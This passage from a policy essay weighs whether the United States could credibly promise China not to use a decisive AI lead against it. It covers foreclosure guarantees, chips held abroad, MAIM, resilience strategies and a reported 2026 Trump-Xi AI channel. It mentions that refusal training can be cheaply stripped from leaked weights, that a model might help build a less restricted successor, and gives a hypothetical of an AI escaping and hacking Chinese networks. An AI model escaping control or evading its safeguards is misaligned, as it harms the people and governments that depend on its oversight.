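A promise could in principle remove the threat of overthrow or attack. It could do very little to protect other countries' rank, because a country whose economy grows at 30 per cent a year takes first place without acting against anyone.

In an earlier example, Chinese leaders counted the loss of rank as 20 and the chance that the Party would later fall as another 30. If they fully believed an American promise to leave the Party alone, they would expect to lose only 20, which is too little to justify a missile strike. They would still have reason to sabotage American AI by hacking if they thought the United States more than 20 per cent likely to gain such a lead. So promises could do more to prevent missile strikes than to prevent hacking.

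### Would the leading country keep its word?

Patell and Guest have made the most detailed study of such promises. They define *trampling* as using a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, and ask how the United States could convince rivals such as China that it would not trample them. They argue that the United States might itself gain by giving up the option of trampling, because a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won.

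A promise made today is hard to rely on because it has to hold in a very different future. In what Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*, the lead itself makes the promise easy to break. Other countries can refuse to trade with a government that breaks its word, but they might have no way to punish one that could defeat them all. American voters might not object either, if breaking a promise to China seemed to benefit them. In the *type shift problem*, the leaders who made the promise change their minds once they have that power, or other people replace them.

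Past American promises have given rivals some protection, but not permanently. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy assured Khrushchev that the United States would not invade Cuba. That promise held for more than 60 years, although the CIA kept plotting to kill Castro. The Trump administration has considered attacking the island.

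Washington would have similar doubts if China led. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but many American officials don't believe it would keep that promise if it were losing a war. A change of leader is less of a worry because Xi is likely to stay in office longer than any American president, but China has no independent legislature or press to object if he breaks his word.

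A government can try to make a promise more believable by giving something up, which political scientists call a costly signal. This works only if a dishonest government would refuse to make the same sacrifice. Patell and Guest show that simply spending money fails this test. Suppose avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 100 to an American government that means to keep its promise. It is worth even more to one that secretly plans to dominate China, because it also gains the chance to carry out that plan, so it would spend at least as much as the honest government to look harmless.

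A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling. But the gain could be enormous, and economic growth could make a fixed penalty trivial. If the American economy grew by 30 per cent a year, a deposit equal to a tenth of its annual income today would equal less than 1 per cent of that income in ten years.

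### Promises that a government could not break

Patell and Guest's most ambitious idea is the *foreclosure guarantee*, an action now that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible later.

**A rule inside the AI.** Developers write *model specifications*, which describe how an AI should behave, and train the AI to follow them. The United States has already promised, in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, to respect other countries' sovereignty. Developers could add this principle to their specifications. If every American model reliably refused to help overthrow a foreign government or plan a disarming strike, a president who wanted to do either would have to do it without AI.

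China would learn little about the Pentagon's copy of an AI model by asking the public version to plan a coup. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to examine the military's copy and keep checking that nobody had altered it. They would also need to be sure that there was no secret model in a data centre they didn't know about. Washington would be reluctant to let them look, because they might learn how to build better AI.

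The guarantee could fail even if nobody cheated. Developers can't yet make a model refuse every forbidden request. A model that would not design weapons might still invent a material that engineers could use in them, or help build a successor that would design them. Closing all these gaps would mean forbidding AI to do a lot of useful research.

A company's specification might have some influence on officials in Beijing, who may not distinguish much between American companies and the American government. When DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, built a program that could beat the best human players of Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power.

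**Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a neutral country and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. This arrangement would be easier to check than a rule built into the AI, because inspectors could count the chips without seeing what they were computing. But inspectors would also need to know how many chips the United States had kept at home. The host would have to notice the attack and destroy the chips before American forces could take them back, and by then the United States might be rich enough that losing them would matter little.

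**Weapons that fire only after an attack.** Engineers might build weapons whose software keeps them locked until it detects an enemy attack. China would have to inspect that software and check that the United States had no large stock of weapons without such a lock. Each side would also worry that the other could fool the sensors. Such a rule would not limit a missile shield, because interceptors fire only at incoming missiles, including those China would launch in retaliation.

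Patell and Guest describe the chip and weapon proposals as speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like them today.

These measures also do little to prevent subversion by human spies. American law normally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert operation before it begins, but he can sometimes tell only eight senior members of Congress, or delay telling anyone. Patell and Guest suggest narrowing these exceptions. But China could not tell whether a president was obeying the new law, because the reports to Congress are secret.

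Delaney would like more research on AI systems that refuse to disempower other countries, and on using AI to detect lies. A good lie detector could show that a president meant to keep a treaty when he signed it. But he could change his mind later, or lose the next election.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that promises would probably not completely reassure Chinese leaders who were certain that the United States wanted to trample them and would gain a decisive advantage. But real leaders would have doubts. They might not be sure that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States will gain it or use it against them.

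Suppose Chinese leaders put each of these chances at 60 per cent, given that the earlier steps have happened, and count the Party's fall as a loss of 100. The chance of all three is about 22 per cent, so their expected loss is 22, just above the 20 that would justify the missile strike. If American promises lowered the last chance from 60 to 50 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 18 and the strike would no longer be worth the risk. But if they were already certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the promises would have to lower the last chance below 20 per cent.

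Chinese leaders might also expect to catch up eventually. The promise would then have to last only until they did, so they could worry less about presidents in the distant future.

Supporters of MAIM are less hopeful. In a 2025 reply to critics, which Patell and Guest quote, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores that states could build trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that no promise could give China certainty, but China doesn't need certainty in the example above.

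The case for MAIM is stronger where the danger does not depend on the rival's intentions. A sincere promise would not help if the rival lost control of its AI. Promises could also backfire. If Washington announced strict rules for AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were coming soon.

### Relying less on trust

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks MAIM's threats are not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the other. His plan is much less reassuring if superintelligence could arrive suddenly and give one country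 that chance.

Mazarr's promise could be paired with Patell and Guest's, so that China would promise not to bomb American data centres and the United States would promise not to trample China. This exchange runs into the commitment problem again. China would have to keep its promise first, while an attack could still make a difference, and the United States would have to keep its promise later, when China could no longer do much about a breach.

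Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan, Resilient Equilibrium, relies more on keeping up with China in AI, watching its progress closely, and preparing American society and its AI industry to withstand attacks and accidents. He argues that nuclear deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could get away with a first strike, and that MAIM gets this lesson backwards by having both sides constantly threaten first strikes.

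Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War for their "AGI Rideout" strategy. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, and do not offer a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

Resilience affects other parts of the inequality, and it would not require either country to trust the other. If the United States protected its data centres well enough to cut a missile strike's chance of stopping its AI project from 50 to 10 per cent, the loss needed to justify the strike would rise from 20 to 100. Chinese leaders should then hold back even if they were certain that the regime would otherwise fall. If China could protect its nuclear forces against AI-enabled weapons, an American lead would be less likely to be decisive.

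However, resilience can make promises harder to check. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, which would help it survive an attack. But inspectors who wanted to rule out a secret AI project would need to know about every large data centre. Beijing could easily mistake a hidden backup for preparations to cheat.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The agreement that Berkowitz reported in September 2026 is far more modest than any of these proposals. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, reports that they will discuss the "risks and benefits" of the technology, besides setting up the channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue, although the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use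 the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Scott Bessent has led the American side and worked on the agreement with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together on safety risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent described an unwritten agreement that goes further, since it would stop AI from being "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

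None of this directly protects any of the four stakes. A president could order an AI-planned attack on China's nuclear forces without breaking the agreement, because a human had given the order. But the agreement could make an accidental war less likely. If an American company's AI escaped and broke into Chinese networks, for example, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

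The talks have not limited economic pressure either. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

Trump came closer to addressing one of Beijing's main fears when, according to Global Times, he told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. American officials have often said this, and the statement leaves open whether Washington would use better weapons to keep China from ever taking the island.

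The Chinese account of the meeting also mentions an action plan for "strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two governments could use it to exchange promises about nuclear deterrents or each other's political systems, but they have not announced any. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".
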